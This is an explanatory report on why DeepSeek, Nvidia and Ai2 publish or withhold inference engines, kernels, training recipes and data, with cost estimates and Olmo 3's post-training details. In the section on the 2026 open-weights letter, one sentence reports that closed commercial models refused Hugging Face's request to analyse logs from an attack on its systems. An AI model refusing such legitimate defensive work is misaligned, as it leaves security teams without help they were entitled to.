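*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafting method that DeepSeek developed with Peking University. A draft model is faster when it guesses a whole block of tokens at once instead of one at a time, but it can mix two plausible continuations, so that "of course" and "no problem" come out as "of problem". DSpark drafts the block in one pass, then uses a tiny extra module to adjust each guess to the token before it. In tests on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, DSpark yielded 16% to 18% more tokens per round than DFlash, the all-at-once method it builds on, and 27% to 31% more than Eagle3, which drafts one token at a time.

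DSpark also decides how many guesses are worth checking. For each token, it estimates the chance that the main model will accept it, provided that it has accepted the ones before. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the draft survives that far. Take a hypothetical draft with estimates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%:

| Tokens checked | Chance that the last one survives | Expected tokens per step | Gain from checking one more |
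|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.95 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% | 2.81 | 44% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.49 | 24% |
| 4 | 41% | 3.90 | 12% |
| 5 | 21% | 4.10 | 5% |

On a busy server, checking one more drafted token for every user might slow each step by 8%, so only the first four tokens are worth checking. On a quiet server, the delay might be 2%, and a fifth is worth checking too. DSpark measures the engine's speed at different batch sizes once, at startup. During each step, it ranks all users' drafted tokens by their chance of being accepted and selects them for checking in that order until the expected total output stops rising. Code and mathematics are more predictable than conversation, so DSpark tends to select longer drafts for them.

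Cheng and colleagues report that, on DeepSeek's live traffic, V4-Flash produced text 60% to 85% faster for each user than with the company's previous drafting method, at the same total output. Skipping unlikely tokens increases total output by much less. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, reports that DeepSeek checks about 30% fewer drafted tokens per step this way and estimates a throughput gain of 4% to 7% at its usual load.

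DeepSeek released DSpark under the MIT licence, along with trained draft models and the code for training new ones, as The Decoder reported. By the end of June 2026, an independent developer, Price, had it running on a modified vLLM. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark*, Price reported single-user decoding at 1.15 to 1.25 times the speed of the model's standard drafting method, measured on two to four workstation GPUs. This measures what vLLM users gain from a DeepSeek release much more cleanly than any result for the 2025 libraries. SGLang supported the method by 6 July, according to LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026), and vLLM's setup guide, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, now uses it by default. By the time DeepSeek published DeepInfer, it had given up any lead over users of the open engines.

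### Replaying the last 128 tokens

Another of DeepInfer's optimisations works only because of how DeepSeek designed the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek-AI, describes a network of 40 layers. Almost every layer combines global attention, which covers the whole input through a compressed cache, with local attention, which covers only the most recent 128 tokens. The upper 20 layers take their global keys and values from the output of layer 20. Most of the prompt can therefore skip those upper layers during prefill, which saves nearly half the computation.

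The local caches of the upper layers are an obstacle. Before the model can generate the first word of an answer, each upper layer needs local keys and values for the last tokens of the prompt, and the engine can get those only by running tokens through the upper layers. Each of those tokens depends on up to 128 earlier ones in the layer below, so an exact calculation over 20 layers would have to start 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens back. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 tokens and ignores earlier tokens in the local part. It found that this approximation had a negligible effect on answer quality, and it also simulated the shortcut during post-training so that the model could adapt.

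This matters because most of the input on DeepSeek's service is already cached. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), reports an average input of 98,400 tokens and a cache hit rate of 97.2% for the service on Huawei chips. That leaves about 2,750 new tokens per request. If the engine still had to run 2,560 of them through the upper layers, it would lose nearly all the saving.

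A similar shortcut reduces storage. DeepSeek used to keep the local keys and values on solid-state drives, where they took up nearly half the space of the stored cache, although users rarely needed them for more than a few minutes. It now keeps them briefly in ordinary memory and replays 128 tokens if they are no longer there. This change and stronger compression of the global cache cut the stored cache to about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's. The global cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 328 kilobytes for the hypothetical model in the first section.

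DeepSeek published this method in its technical report before it published DeepInfer. SGLang supported the replay by 10 September 2026 (LMSYS, 2026). Releasing the weights gave DeepSeek a reason to disclose part of its serving method, because outside engines would otherwise have run such an unusual model slowly or badly.

### What DeepInfer contains and omits

DeepInfer runs one model, V4.1-Flash, and loads the version from 17 October by default. It supports Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 950 processors, but not Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, for which DeepSeek wrote its 2025 libraries. DeepInfer has two features that make its output identical from one run to the next, but Riley reports that they work only on Nvidia chips. All the performance figures published in October also came from Nvidia hardware.

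The release includes the kernels, DSpark, the replay method, structured output (which forces an answer into a format such as a database record) and code for spreading a model over many GPUs. It also has a scheduler that keeps GPUs from waiting for the ordinary processor, or CPU. *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), explains the scheduler from the code. In a simpler engine, the CPU collects the tokens from one step and updates every request before starting the next step. In DeepInfer, the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one.

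Speculative decoding complicates this. If a request has 1,000 tokens in its cache and the GPU is checking three more, the CPU doesn't yet know whether the next step starts from 1,001 tokens or 1,004. So it reserves enough space for the longest case, and a kernel on the GPU corrects the lengths once the result is known. The engine also delays freeing memory until the GPU has finished with it. A reader might grasp the idea quickly from a paper, but the code shows all the cases that can go wrong, which is probably what an engineer at a rival company would most like to see.

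The published version does offline inference: a program hands it a batch of prompts and collects the answers. Anyone who wants to run a large live service has to supply several missing parts:

- **KV cache management.** DeepSeek withheld the software that stores caches across many machines and finds them again.
- **Load balancing.** The software that divides requests among copies of the engine is also missing. (The code that evens out work among experts inside one copy is there.)
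- **Separate prefill and decode.** Operators have to finish this themselves, although the documentation describes most of the engine's side of the work as done.

The limits of the release closely match the objections DeepSeek raised in April 2025. Because the engine serves only one model, it doesn't have to suit anyone else's. Leaving out the cache and load-balancing code removes much of the dependence on internal systems. DeepSeek has promised to add code only for its own future models, which it has to write anyway. Some names in the code, such as LLMEngine and SamplerOutput, also appear in early versions of vLLM, so DeepInfer may well descend from the fork that DeepSeek had thought too tangled to publish.

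### Running the same model on vLLM

vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* gives instructions for running the same model, so users have a choice of engine.

| | DeepInfer | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | More than 1,000 architectures |
| Chips | Nvidia Blackwell and Huawei Ascend 950 | Hundreds of types |
| Separate prefill and decode | Operator must finish it | Supported for DeepSeek V4 |
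| KV cache management | Withheld for large services | Included |
| DSpark | Included | Included |
| Who decides on changes | DeepSeek | Maintainers from many organisations |

vLLM's makers had already built cache management and separate prefill and decode for the earlier V4 models, as vLLM describes. On speed, the 6% gap that Simpson reported would rarely justify a separate engine for a company that also runs other models.

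Deployment size is a bigger obstacle for on-premises customers. Riley reports that the smallest arrangement DeepSeek describes as efficient uses 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. By contrast, LMSYS tested V4.1-Flash with SGLang on four GB300s. A hospital or law firm that wants to run the model on site would almost certainly choose vLLM or SGLang. DeepInfer is more useful to large hosting companies and to engine developers who want to copy parts of it.

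A companion release, deepseek-recipe, may help more of these customers. Despite its name, it is not a training recipe. It converts a chat application's structured messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads, then converts the model's output back into a structured reply. Special markers in the sequence show where each message, tool call or stretch of reasoning begins. A hosting company that writes its own converter can misplace a marker, and the model may then misuse a tool or lose track of its instructions even though the weights are correct. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), deepseek-recipe follows the same logic as DeepSeek's official interface. Releasing it gives away little that a competitor could sell and protects the model's reputation when other companies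 host it.

### What a secret optimisation is worth

DeepSeek disclosed enough about its income to allow a rough estimate of what a trick like DSpark's selective checking is worth. Riley gives its revenue as $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. If an optimisation raises throughput by a fraction $g$, the extra revenue in a year is

$$\$38 \times g \times N \times 8{,}760$$

for $N$ GPUs that run all 8,760 hours of the year.

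| Throughput gain | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for a year | 128 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.52 | $107,000 | $1.7 million |
| 7% | $2.66 | $186,000 | $3.0 million |

This assumes that customers buy all the extra capacity at the same price. If demand is flat, the gain is only the cost of the GPUs that the company can switch off or rent out, which is likely to be much lower.

The table shows the value of having the optimisation, which DeepSeek keeps when it publishes, but it risks losing its advantage over competitors. If rivals adopt the method and everyone cuts prices by the same 4% to 7%, customers get the whole gain and DeepSeek's extra revenue disappears. If rivals would have worked out something equivalent within three months anyway, keeping the method secret would have been worth only about $430,000 to $750,000 on 128 GPUs. They might have needed less time than that,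 because DFlash and Eagle3 were already public.

For a company with eight GPUs, the gain would barely pay for one engineer, so it makes more sense to wait for someone else to publish the method. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 GPUs would earn $133 million to $233 million more a year, if its operator could sell that much extra capacity. Large operators therefore have the most to gain from inventing such methods, and also the most to lose by publishing them if rivals couldn't easily copy them otherwise.

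### Why DeepSeek published its engine

*DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek presented the release as a way to help developers and companies build private and public cloud deployments with lower computing costs and less energy use. DeepSeek may well mean this, but it probably also had commercial reasons.

DeepSeek may share its software to encourage adoption of its models. It doesn't collect a fee when someone else hosts them, but chip companies and engine developers do free engineering work to support a popular design, as they did for V4. This motive explains the 2025 libraries and the early work with vLLM and SGLang fairly well. It is a less convincing explanation for DeepInfer, because both of those engines already ran V4.1-Flash when DeepInfer came out.

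Recruitment is another plausible motive, though there is little evidence for it. Good systems engineers like to work on code that their peers can read, so a company that publishes can attract them without matching the highest salaries. But DeepSeek's announcement doesn't mention hiring, and the kernels and papers it had already published would have provided most of the benefit.

The evidence is better that DeepSeek wanted to support Huawei's Ascend chips. American export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and The Decoder described DSpark as a strategic gain for DeepSeek under those controls. On 1 December DeepSeek (2026) released production code for DeepInfer on Ascend and said it wanted to help more teams deploy models on Chinese hardware. It reported a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and 138 tokens a second for each stream, with real users and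 inputs averaging 98,000 tokens.

Revenue on that hardware was 118 yuan per chip-hour at off-peak prices, or about $17 at seven yuan to the dollar. That is less than half the $38 that Riley reports, though the two figures may come from different workloads, and a weaker chip can still be profitable if it is cheap enough. In the *Science and Technology Daily* article, Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at a Chinese research institute, argued that serving models on domestic chips would free scarce high-end chips for developing new models. DeepSeek would gain from that shift even if its competitors also used the code, because more people would be using Ascend chips and finding faults in Huawei's software.

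DeepSeek may also think that its scale protects it. With few users, most experts handle only a token or two each time the GPU reads their weights, so the reading is largely wasted. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 64 to 128 GPUs during decode and gathers enough requests to keep them busy. One of its clusters handles 155 trillion tokens a day, most of them presumably cached input. A smaller host could download DeepInfer but would still lack that traffic. But scale doesn't protect DeepSeek from Alibaba or a large American cloud company, which could supply the traffic itself.

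Huawei support seems to me the best explanation of the December release.

The October release is harder to explain by a single motive. By then DSpark and the replay method were public and the open engines were nearly as fast as DeepSeek's, so the code contained few secrets.

### Whether the missing parts are the valuable ones

The withheld cache software probably matters far more to DeepSeek's costs than DSpark's selective checking. With inputs of 98,400 tokens and a hit rate of 97.2%, the engine processes about 2,750 new tokens per request. At a hit rate of 90%, it would process 9,840, or 3.6 times as many. Load balancing also affects costs, because users of an overloaded copy of the engine wait while other copies sit idle. A company that wanted to look open while keeping its main cost advantage would withhold these parts.

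But DeepSeek has explained a lot about how they work. Riley reports that it described both systems in a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The V4.1-Flash technical report covers details such as how long the service keeps each kind of cache (at least 72 hours for the global part) and how much of each machine's memory it sets aside for the local part (10%). DeepSeek also published 3FS, a file system it used for cache lookups, in February 2025. These disclosures suggest that the company isn't trying to protect the design as a trade secret.

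The technical excuse is also believable. Cache software has to track which machines exist, which have failed, how the network connects them and who may read which data, and every large operator handles these things differently. DeepSeek gave the same reason in April 2025, when it was withholding the entire engine. It has since released the parts that were easiest to detach, as one would expect if the reason were true.

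Most likely the unreleased parts are valuable and hard to separate, and DeepSeek has little incentive to release them quickly. Competitors can read the design but must still build and debug their own version, which might take a capable team months. Having the code would not by itself give them DeepSeek's cache hit rate, which also depends on how often users return to the same conversations and how much storage the operator buys. A customer with a single server loses much less without these parts, since it does not need to balance load across servers and can keep its cache on one machine.

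## Nvidia: publishing software that sells hardware

DeepSeek withheld its software for storing KV caches across many machines and balancing load between copies of its engine. Nvidia publishes a framework, Dynamo, that does both, and DeepSeek's competitors are free to use it. DeepSeek sells tokens, so it can lose customers to anyone who produces them more cheaply, whereas Nvidia sells the GPUs that companies usually need to produce cheap tokens.

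### The economics of complements

Two goods are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. GPUs and AI software are complements, since neither is much use without the other.

A hypothetical chipmaker sells servers for $300,000 and spends $100,000 to build each one. Buyers also need a serving engine from another company, which charges $100,000 per server. 1,000 customers buy a server at the total price of $400,000, and 1,500 would buy one if the total were $300,000.

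| Serving engine | Buyer pays | Servers the chipmaker sells | Chipmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $100,000 | $400,000 | 1,000 | $200 million |
| Free, and runs only on this chipmaker's servers | $300,000 | 1,500 | $300 million |
| Free, and runs equally well on a rival's servers, which 600 buyers choose | $300,000 | 900 | $180 million |

The chipmaker could spend nearly $100 million a year on writing a free engine and still be better off. But if the engine runs just as well on a rival's servers, the chipmaker may earn less than it did when the software was expensive. So it wants software to be cheap and plentiful, and to run best on its own chips.

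A free compiled program would save the buyer the same $100,000, so the saving alone doesn't explain why a chipmaker would publish source code. Publishing the source also lets customers adapt the engine to their own models and lets outsiders fix it. Nvidia gives away some software with its source and some without.

### What Nvidia publishes and what it keeps closed

| Software | What it does | What users receive |
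|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM and NeMo | Train and finetune models on many GPUs | Source code |
| TensorRT-LLM | Serves models | Source code, plus some compiled kernels |
| Dynamo | Coordinates serving engines across a data centre | Source code |
| CUTLASS | Supplies building blocks for matrix kernels | Source code |
| cuBLAS | Multiplies matrices | A free compiled library |
| cuDNN | Runs attention and other common operations | A free compiled library with an open interface layer |

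Nvidia described its serving engine as open source when it announced the first public release in October 2023, in *Optimizing Inference on LLMs with TensorRT-LLM, Now Publicly Available*, but important parts were closed. The engine became "fully open-source, with developments moved to GitHub" on 22 March 2025, according to the project's front page, *TensorRT LLM*. Release notes from that year, *TensorRT-LLM Release 0.19.0*, list the C++ runtime and an 8-bit matrix kernel as newly open. The runtime controls how requests share the GPU, so for well over a year users could read how the engine defined each model but not all the code that scheduled their requests.

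Nvidia also offered a livestream to show outsiders how to add features and tests under the new arrangement. SemiAnalysis's fix for DeepSeek V4 is the kind of help a company can't easily get while its code is private. Some kernels stayed closed after March 2025. That year the public repository still held trtllm-gen, a family of kernels for Blackwell chips, as compiled machine code.

cuBLAS and cuDNN sit lower in the stack, and many AI programs rely on them. cuBLAS contains many versions of matrix multiplication and picks one to suit the chip and the size of the matrices. Its source would show competitors how Nvidia's engineers get the most out of each chip, and Nvidia probably needs little outside help with it. AMD publishes the source of its own equivalents, rocBLAS and MIOpen, perhaps because a company with fewer users has more to gain from contributors. An on-premises customer can copy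 cuBLAS to an air-gapped server without trouble, but depends on Nvidia for fixes.

Nvidia is most open with code that other companies want to change, and much of that code is of little use without Nvidia's chips. Nvidia describes TensorRT-LLM's kernels as "specially designed for NVIDIA hardware".

The training framework Megatron has a similar history. In *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, a January 2026 Interconnects interview, the Nvidia vice president recalls some companies claiming in 2017 that developers could not build transformers (the design behind today's language models) with Nvidia's technology. Nvidia wrote Megatron to prove them wrong and released it in 2019. It was hard to use for years, but the interviewer, Nathan Lambert, now hears founders of new AI companies say "Just use Megatron". The Apertus team used it to train its models on Nvidia chips.

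### Nemotron's recipes and data

Nvidia also trains a family of language models called Nemotron and publishes much of what went into them. Interconnects lists recipes, code and datasets among the releases for Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2025 with 31.6 billion weights. Nvidia began publishing pretraining data in 2025. Few companies do this, because the owners of the text might sue.

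Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model with 550 billion weights, followed in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), it scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) introduced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in October, and in November Nvidia added a chemistry dataset and post-training recipes for scientific work. The licences differ between items, as Nvidia's *Nemotron’s Open Secret* explains, so a company that wants to reuse the whole pipeline has to read several sets of terms.

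Catanzaro gives two reasons for this work. First, Nvidia has to predict what future models will require of its chips, such as how precisely the models store numbers and how much traffic a mixture-of-experts model sends over the network. Customers like Meta know some of the answers but keep them secret, having paid a lot to find them. Nvidia therefore trains its own models, with about 500 people working on them more or less full time. Second, Nvidia can sell more systems when more people build with AI. Catanzaro says that "this is actually a business decision" and not charity.

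Only the second reason requires Nvidia to publish anything. Nvidia would have to run most of the experiments anyway, so the main downsides of releasing the results are the work of preparing them and whatever competitors learn. AMD's chip designers can read the recipes too, though Nvidia's designers see the results first. A company that makes its money by selling access to its models doesn't have these advantages. Lambert tells Catanzaro that only a company like Nvidia has an obvious business model for open models.

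### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March, bringing other developers into the project. The eight founding members were Mistral AI, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Sarvam, Black Forest Labs, Perplexity, Cursor and LangChain. They agreed to pool expertise, data and computing power to develop a model on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's hosted computing service, and then release it openly.

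ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks* (2026) lists data, evaluation frameworks, research and experts as examples of what coalition members contribute, but not the members' own training code or serving engines. It also reports that Nvidia would develop a base model with Mistral. On 1 December Nvidia announced that cybersecurity partners had joined the coalition and that members' data and expertise had gone into Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027.

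Sharing like this makes economic sense. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) cites two estimates that about 80% of the computing for a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final training run. Companies that tell each other which experiments failed can avoid paying to repeat them. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories already benefit from this through their detailed technical reports.

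Lambert also describes the main obstacle, which is that companies copy open tools, improve them in private and sell the better version. In Lambert's view, no truly open recipe existed in May 2026 for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia had published recipes for Nano by then, but Nano is small for a model of this type. The coalition doesn't remove this obstacle, since members can work on the shared model and still keep their best tools private.

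### The 2026 open letter

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, after Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, that rivalled the best American models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft coordinated the letter and counts 235 signatories by 2 August.

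The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one from scratch. They say the added competition lowers prices, and that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think a ban would be worse for security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many independent researchers can find faults that a single company would miss. They ask the government to expand access to computing, pay for shared "datasets, tools, evaluation frameworks" and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

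The letter mentions software mostly as history. The signatories begin with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and later cite open-source software as evidence that transparency can be safer than secrecy. Only the word "tools" in their requests could cover serving engines, kernels or training code, so a company can sign the letter and keep its entire training stack secret. This weakens the comparison between open weights and open-source software, since weights can be released without any of the code that produced them. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to open the rest of Nvidia's software so that AMD and Intel could run it equally well.

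Several writers questioned the signatories' motives. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that chip companies gain from every additional model. Tom's Hardware added that organisations that run open weights on their own machines have no in-house alternative like Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium.

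In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, suggests that Nvidia also wants to keep its customers small. If many companies train and run models, none may be strong enough to design its own chips. This motive differs from the one in the server example because Nvidia would gain bargaining power even if total sales stayed the same.

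Self-interest doesn't explain the signatures as well as these critics imply. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed the longer version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, as did AMD and Intel, which compete with Nvidia. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. That may be right, but if self-interest can explain both signing and not signing, it does little to predict which companies would sign.

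People with something to sell can still be right. theCUBE Research's *Jensen Just Made the Ammunition Free*, whose author discloses that they sell help with running downloaded models, says "The letter is right, and it is an ad". A financial interest is a good reason to check each claim separately. Open weights plainly let customers run a model on their own machines, but the claim that they favour defenders is much less certain. Axios reports that Hugging Face used open models to study the logs of an attack on its systems after commercial closed models refused the job, but that is a single case. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely. He worries that a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years, and he wants testing before release to settle such questions.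 Anthropic says it doesn't seek a ban on open weights. This part of the dispute concerns what a model can do, so it has little bearing on whether a company should publish a serving engine.

### Nvidia kernels on other chips

AMD's GPUs resemble Nvidia's closely enough that programmers can convert a lot of CUDA code. AMD's programming system, HIP, copies much of CUDA's vocabulary, and AMD supplies tools that do most of the translation. A simple kernel, such as one for an activation function, may need few changes. Fast attention kernels are harder to convert because they are tuned for one chip. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, for example, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. The amount of fast on-chip memory and the instructions for multiplying small matrices also differ, so a translated kernel may give correct answers but be too slow to be worth using.

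Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips differ more from Nvidia's GPUs. They rely on large matrix units that programmers control with Google's or Huawei's own tools, so owners of these chips can use a CUDA kernel only as a description of the method. DeepSeek had to supply separate production code to run DeepInfer on Ascend.

That description is still useful, because a good kernel shows what to keep in fast memory, in which order to do the steps and where lower precision is safe. After DeepSeek published FlashMLA for Nvidia's Hopper chips, AMD and several Chinese chipmakers offered versions for their own hardware. But users of other chips had to wait for an engineer to rewrite DeepSeek's code, which ran immediately on Hopper GPUs.

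Nvidia benefits from that head start whenever researchers write their first version in CUDA. It has tried to win them over since 2006, when its chief scientist brought CUDA to Berkeley. Catanzaro, then a student there, spent about 15 minutes rewriting a small piece of a machine-learning program in CUDA, and it ran about 200 times faster than on one thread of an ordinary processor. He says Nvidia welcomes competition but is "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

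Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, reduces the rewriting. The programmer describes what to do with a tile, a small block of a matrix, and the compiler divides the work among the chip's threads. For example, a kernel that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices might split the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 × 128. The compiler can use the same source code to assign each tile to groups of 32 threads on an Nvidia chip or 64 on an AMD chip. vLLM has an attention kernel in Triton that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

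The compiler sometimes produces slower code than an expert would write, especially for new chips. TileLang, a newer language from researchers at Peking University, gives the programmer more control over which memory holds each tile and how loading overlaps with calculation. DeepSeek published TileLang kernels alongside CUDA ones for its V3.2 model in September 2025. TileLang supports Nvidia and AMD chips, and a related project adapts it to Ascend.

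Without a shared language, an engine with 50 kernels that supports four kinds of chip would need 200 hand-written programs. With one, it might need only 50, plus 20 hand-tuned versions (one per chip) of the five kernels that take up most of the running time. Each chip also needs a compiler, which the chip's maker usually writes and maintains. Owners of AMD or Huawei hardware then depend less on whether a kernel's author chooses to support their chip, and more on how quickly AMD's or Huawei's compiler engineers support its newest features.

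## Ai2's Olmo 3 and the scrutiny of published post-training code

Nvidia gives away training recipes partly because they help it sell GPUs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has no GPUs to sell, but it publishes nearly everything it uses to build its Olmo language models. In 2025, researchers outside Ai2 found faults in reinforcement-learning code that many open projects shared. Ai2 built corrections for these faults into Olmo 3, which it released that November.

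### What Ai2 released

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The Base models have had no post-training. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. A fourth set, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that researchers can study that step by itself.

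| Part | What Ai2 published |
|---|---|
| Data | The exact text and examples for each stage, including a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, and the larger pools it selected them from |
| Weights | Final models and checkpoints from along the way |
| Training code | OLMo-core for pretraining and supervised finetuning, Open Instruct for the later post-training stages |
| Other code | Programs that remove duplicates, keep test questions out of the training data and score the models |
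| Records | Logs of the training runs |

VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reports that the Olmo 3 models, like earlier Olmo releases, are licensed under Apache 2.0.

Ai2 used two open-weight models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, to generate most of the example reasoning in its training data. It used OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 to generate test cases for programming problems, and it reused programming examples from Nvidia's Nemotron data. Outsiders can train on the finished files, but they could not regenerate all of them if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1.

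Nathan Lambert, the Interconnects writer who interviewed Nvidia's Catanzaro, was a core contributor to Olmo 3. Interconnects' launch post, *Olmo 3*, argues that fully open models have to compete on performance, not just replicate models released 6 to 12 months earlier.

### The post-training stages

The 32B Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million. Training the base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine.

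Post-training began with supervised finetuning on about 2.25 million examples, most with long written-out reasoning. Ai2 tried four learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) in parallel, using 256 GPUs for each, then averaged the weights of two of the resulting models. It ran this stage in OLMo-core because that was eight times faster than Open Instruct.

The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Ai2 took the better answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. In a trial on a 7B model, training it to imitate only the better answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, because the model had already learned from stronger examples. Training on the contrast between the two raised the score to 72.9.

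The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. A program compared mathematical answers with the correct ones, ran code against tests and checked whether replies followed exact instructions, such as a required format. Another language model graded ordinary conversation. Ai2 found that this stage worked better after DPO than directly after finetuning. On the 7B model, the average score was 71.9 with only finetuning and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with DPO between them.

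Most of the work in this last stage was serving. The 32B run used 20 machines to generate answers with vLLM and eight to train on them, and the trainer still spent 75% of its time waiting. Answers averaged about 14,600 tokens, but some reached the limit of 32,000. Ai2 started a new answer whenever one finished, because waiting for the whole batch would have wasted up to 54% of the engine's capacity. It also loaded new weights into the engine without waiting for answers in progress to finish. Together with better threading, these changes raised output in a two-machine test from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second.

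Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 after continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to its paper *Olmo 3*. At the same price per GPU-hour, the extra training would have cost about $226,000.

| Test | After finetuning | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
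| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

The largest gain was on IFBench, but the training prompts included constraints from that test's companion training set. The longer run also erased all of DPO's gains in conversation. Ai2 stopped the run for lack of computing power while the scores were still improving.

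### Ai2's budget and current work

The $2.75 million excludes the cost of the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. If those experiments took 80% of all the computing, as in the estimates for leading models that Lambert cited, the total would be nearer $14 million. A group that starts from Ai2's recipe can skip many of those experiments, and that saving is probably worth more to it than the code.

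Ai2 needs donors to pay for this work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's work on open models for science, about half of it from Nvidia. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is also giving the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, but for a climate model. GeekWire, which published that article, also reported in 2026 that Ali Farhadi had stepped down as Ai2's chief executive.

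Ai2 is still publishing. In October 2026 it presented Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, two experiments with different model designs, at a research conference. On 30 November it began a week of four releases with Olmicro, a set of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as a way to study how models learn on modest hardware. A day later, Ai2 released a research agent with 4 billion weights, along with its code and data, in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. These models are far too small to compete with the best Chinese open-weight models, but a university group can afford to retrain them.

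### Two biases in GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the software has to turn the scores of a model's answers into changes to its weights. Olmo 3 does this with a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method DeepSeek published in 2024. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares the answers with one another. If $G$ answers receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ (usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong), the advantage of answer $i$ is

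$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training tries to maximise the average, over all the answers to many questions, of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. The clip limits how much one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. DeepSeek's version also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, but many projects omit that term.

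*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) explains that GRPO is in effect supervised finetuning on the model's own answers, with a different weight on each token. A positive weight makes the token more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

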